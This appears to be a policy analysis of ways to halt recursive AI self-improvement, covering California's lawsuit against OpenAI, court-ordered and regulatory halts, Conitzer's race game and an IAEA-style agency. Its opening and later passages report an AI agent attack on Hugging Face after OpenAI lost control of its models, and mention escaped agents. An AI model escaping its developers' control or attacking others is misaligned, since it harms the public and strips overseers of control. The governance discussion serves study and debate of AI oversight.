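On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state law against unfair competition and public nuisances. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had released the models. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and deliberately removed protections during internal experiments.

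He wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its AI safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Breaking such an order could put the company in contempt of court, which would be a stronger sanction against unsafe training than anything in the table above.

A court-ordered halt would also be slow. The attack ended on 13 July, Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and he filed the suit 126 days after the attack. A judge can issue a temporary order before trial, but would still need evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

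No court has tested the allegations, and even basic facts are in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's own timeline, the company informed Hugging Face. A company spokesman says that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

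### A legal power to block

Amodei's June essay proposes regulating AI much like aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to pass tests run by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment, or reverse a release.

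A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government licence and inspection, which Amodei calls a "regulatory markets" approach. Competing testers might keep up with the technology better than an agency could. They might also compete to be lenient if the AI companies chose and paid them. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers at random, though that would sometimes mean sending people who know the company's systems less well.

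The June proposal targets deployment, although testing for automated research would produce evidence about the improvement loop. Only the waiting period in his November essay would directly keep a new model out of research. According to Reuters, a bill in Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The audits would give officials more information but wouldn't necessarily let them order a halt.

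Regulatory capture is a serious risk for all these schemes. Few people outside the companies understand frontier training, so a regulator would hire from the companies and lose staff to them. Large companies could also shape the tests around their own methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The same rule could apply to officials, who could also have to wait for a period after leaving office before joining a company they had regulated.

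A government could also abuse the power to order a halt, for example by stopping a company because it had criticised the president, or by holding back one developer while a favoured rival caught up. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections depend on a standard that a judge can apply, and people who work on the problem don't agree on one. At an October event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, a group including Conitzer tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. Their suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the group disagreed so widely because its members were imagining different outcomes.

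Limiting how long an order lasts would help with both abuse and weak evidence. Suppose a halt costs a company $10 million a day and might prevent $1 billion of damage, the level at which California's law begins to treat a risk as catastrophic. A one-day halt is worth its cost if the chance of preventing the damage is above 1%, and a 30-day halt if the chance is above 30%. An engineer or inspector could therefore be allowed to order a one-day halt on suspicion, which is often all anyone will have on the first day because the computation may be unreadable. A longer halt would need a judge and better evidence.

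### If the other side carries on

Even a well-designed halt may look pointless to a company that expects its rivals to continue. Conitzer examines this reasoning with a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but also creates an expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally.

If both start, the damage might add up to 2*r*. It might also stay at *r*, for instance if RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, so that a second attempt makes no difference. With *r* = 1.5, one player's results are as follows.

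| Your choice | Rival refrains | Rival starts, risks add up | Rival starts, risks don't add up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start RSI | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Refrain | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the risks add up, refraining is better whatever the rival does, because starting hurts the player who does it. If the risks don't add up, refraining is still better when the rival refrains, but starting is better when the rival starts, because the damage is coming anyway and the second player can still collect the benefit. Two outcomes are then stable, one where both players refrain and one where both start, and both players prefer the first.

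Conitzer's game with risks that add up is a prisoner's dilemma, a common description of the AI race, only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, each side does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. Below 0.5, both players gain from RSI, and above 1, neither has a reason to start.

Conitzer illustrates risks that are not additive with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, a single candle will burn it down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light one may as well do the same. They could have reached this absurd position gradually, by lighting small candles for years without harm and then carrying on when only large ones were for sale. Conitzer suggests AI developers may be doing something similar by treating recursive self-improvement as one more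 step in a race they are used to running.

How sure of the rival's plans does a player have to be before starting makes sense? If the risks don't add up and the rival starts with probability *q*, starting beats refraining when

*q* > 1 − 1/*r*

The threshold is one third when *r* = 1.5 and 90% when *r* = 10. The more dangerous RSI is, the more certain a player must be that the rival will go ahead before doing the same. The mere possibility that a rival is going ahead is therefore a weak argument for running a very large risk, though certainty would be a stronger one.

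The game leaves out the fear of losing ground. Conitzer assumes that a player gets no benefit from the rival's RSI and says that this number doesn't affect his argument, which is right if the effect is the same whether or not the player also starts. But a government may think that being the only one without RSI would be a disaster in itself. If that counts as a further loss of 1, the threshold for *r* = 1.5 falls from one third to one fifth. In the version where risks add up, refraining is also no longer the better choice when the rival starts. The rivalry objection is strongest for people who fear a rival's victory about as much as they fear the technology.

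The game also models starting RSI as pressing a button once, which Conitzer acknowledges is a simplification. In practice, a company can slow down for a month, watch what others do and resume. A short halt is therefore less risky than it appears in the table, as long as the company can find out what its rivals are doing.

### An international authority

As of December 2026, no international body can order a halt. In 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI projects. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and could support an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year.

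IAEA inspectors can't shut down a reactor. They report a breach to the agency's board, which can refer it to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could embarrass either country but not stop it. It would also be far too slow to respond to an escaped agent or a bad training update.

Such an agency could still change the decision that Conitzer describes. Suppose two governments each see a 50% chance that the other will secretly start RSI. With *r* = 1.5 and risks that don't add together, both will start, because 50% is above the threshold of one third. If inspections cut the estimate to 20%, both do better by refraining, without being ordered to. If they also fear losing ground, the threshold falls to 20%, and inspections would have to bring the estimate below that.

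The inspectors would need to see more than a published safety report, because each side would worry about how the company uses unreleased models in its research. A treaty could also set the trigger and length of a halt in advance and leave each government to order it at home. Companies already have to obey their own governments, but each government would still need a way to check that the others had given the order and that companies had complied.
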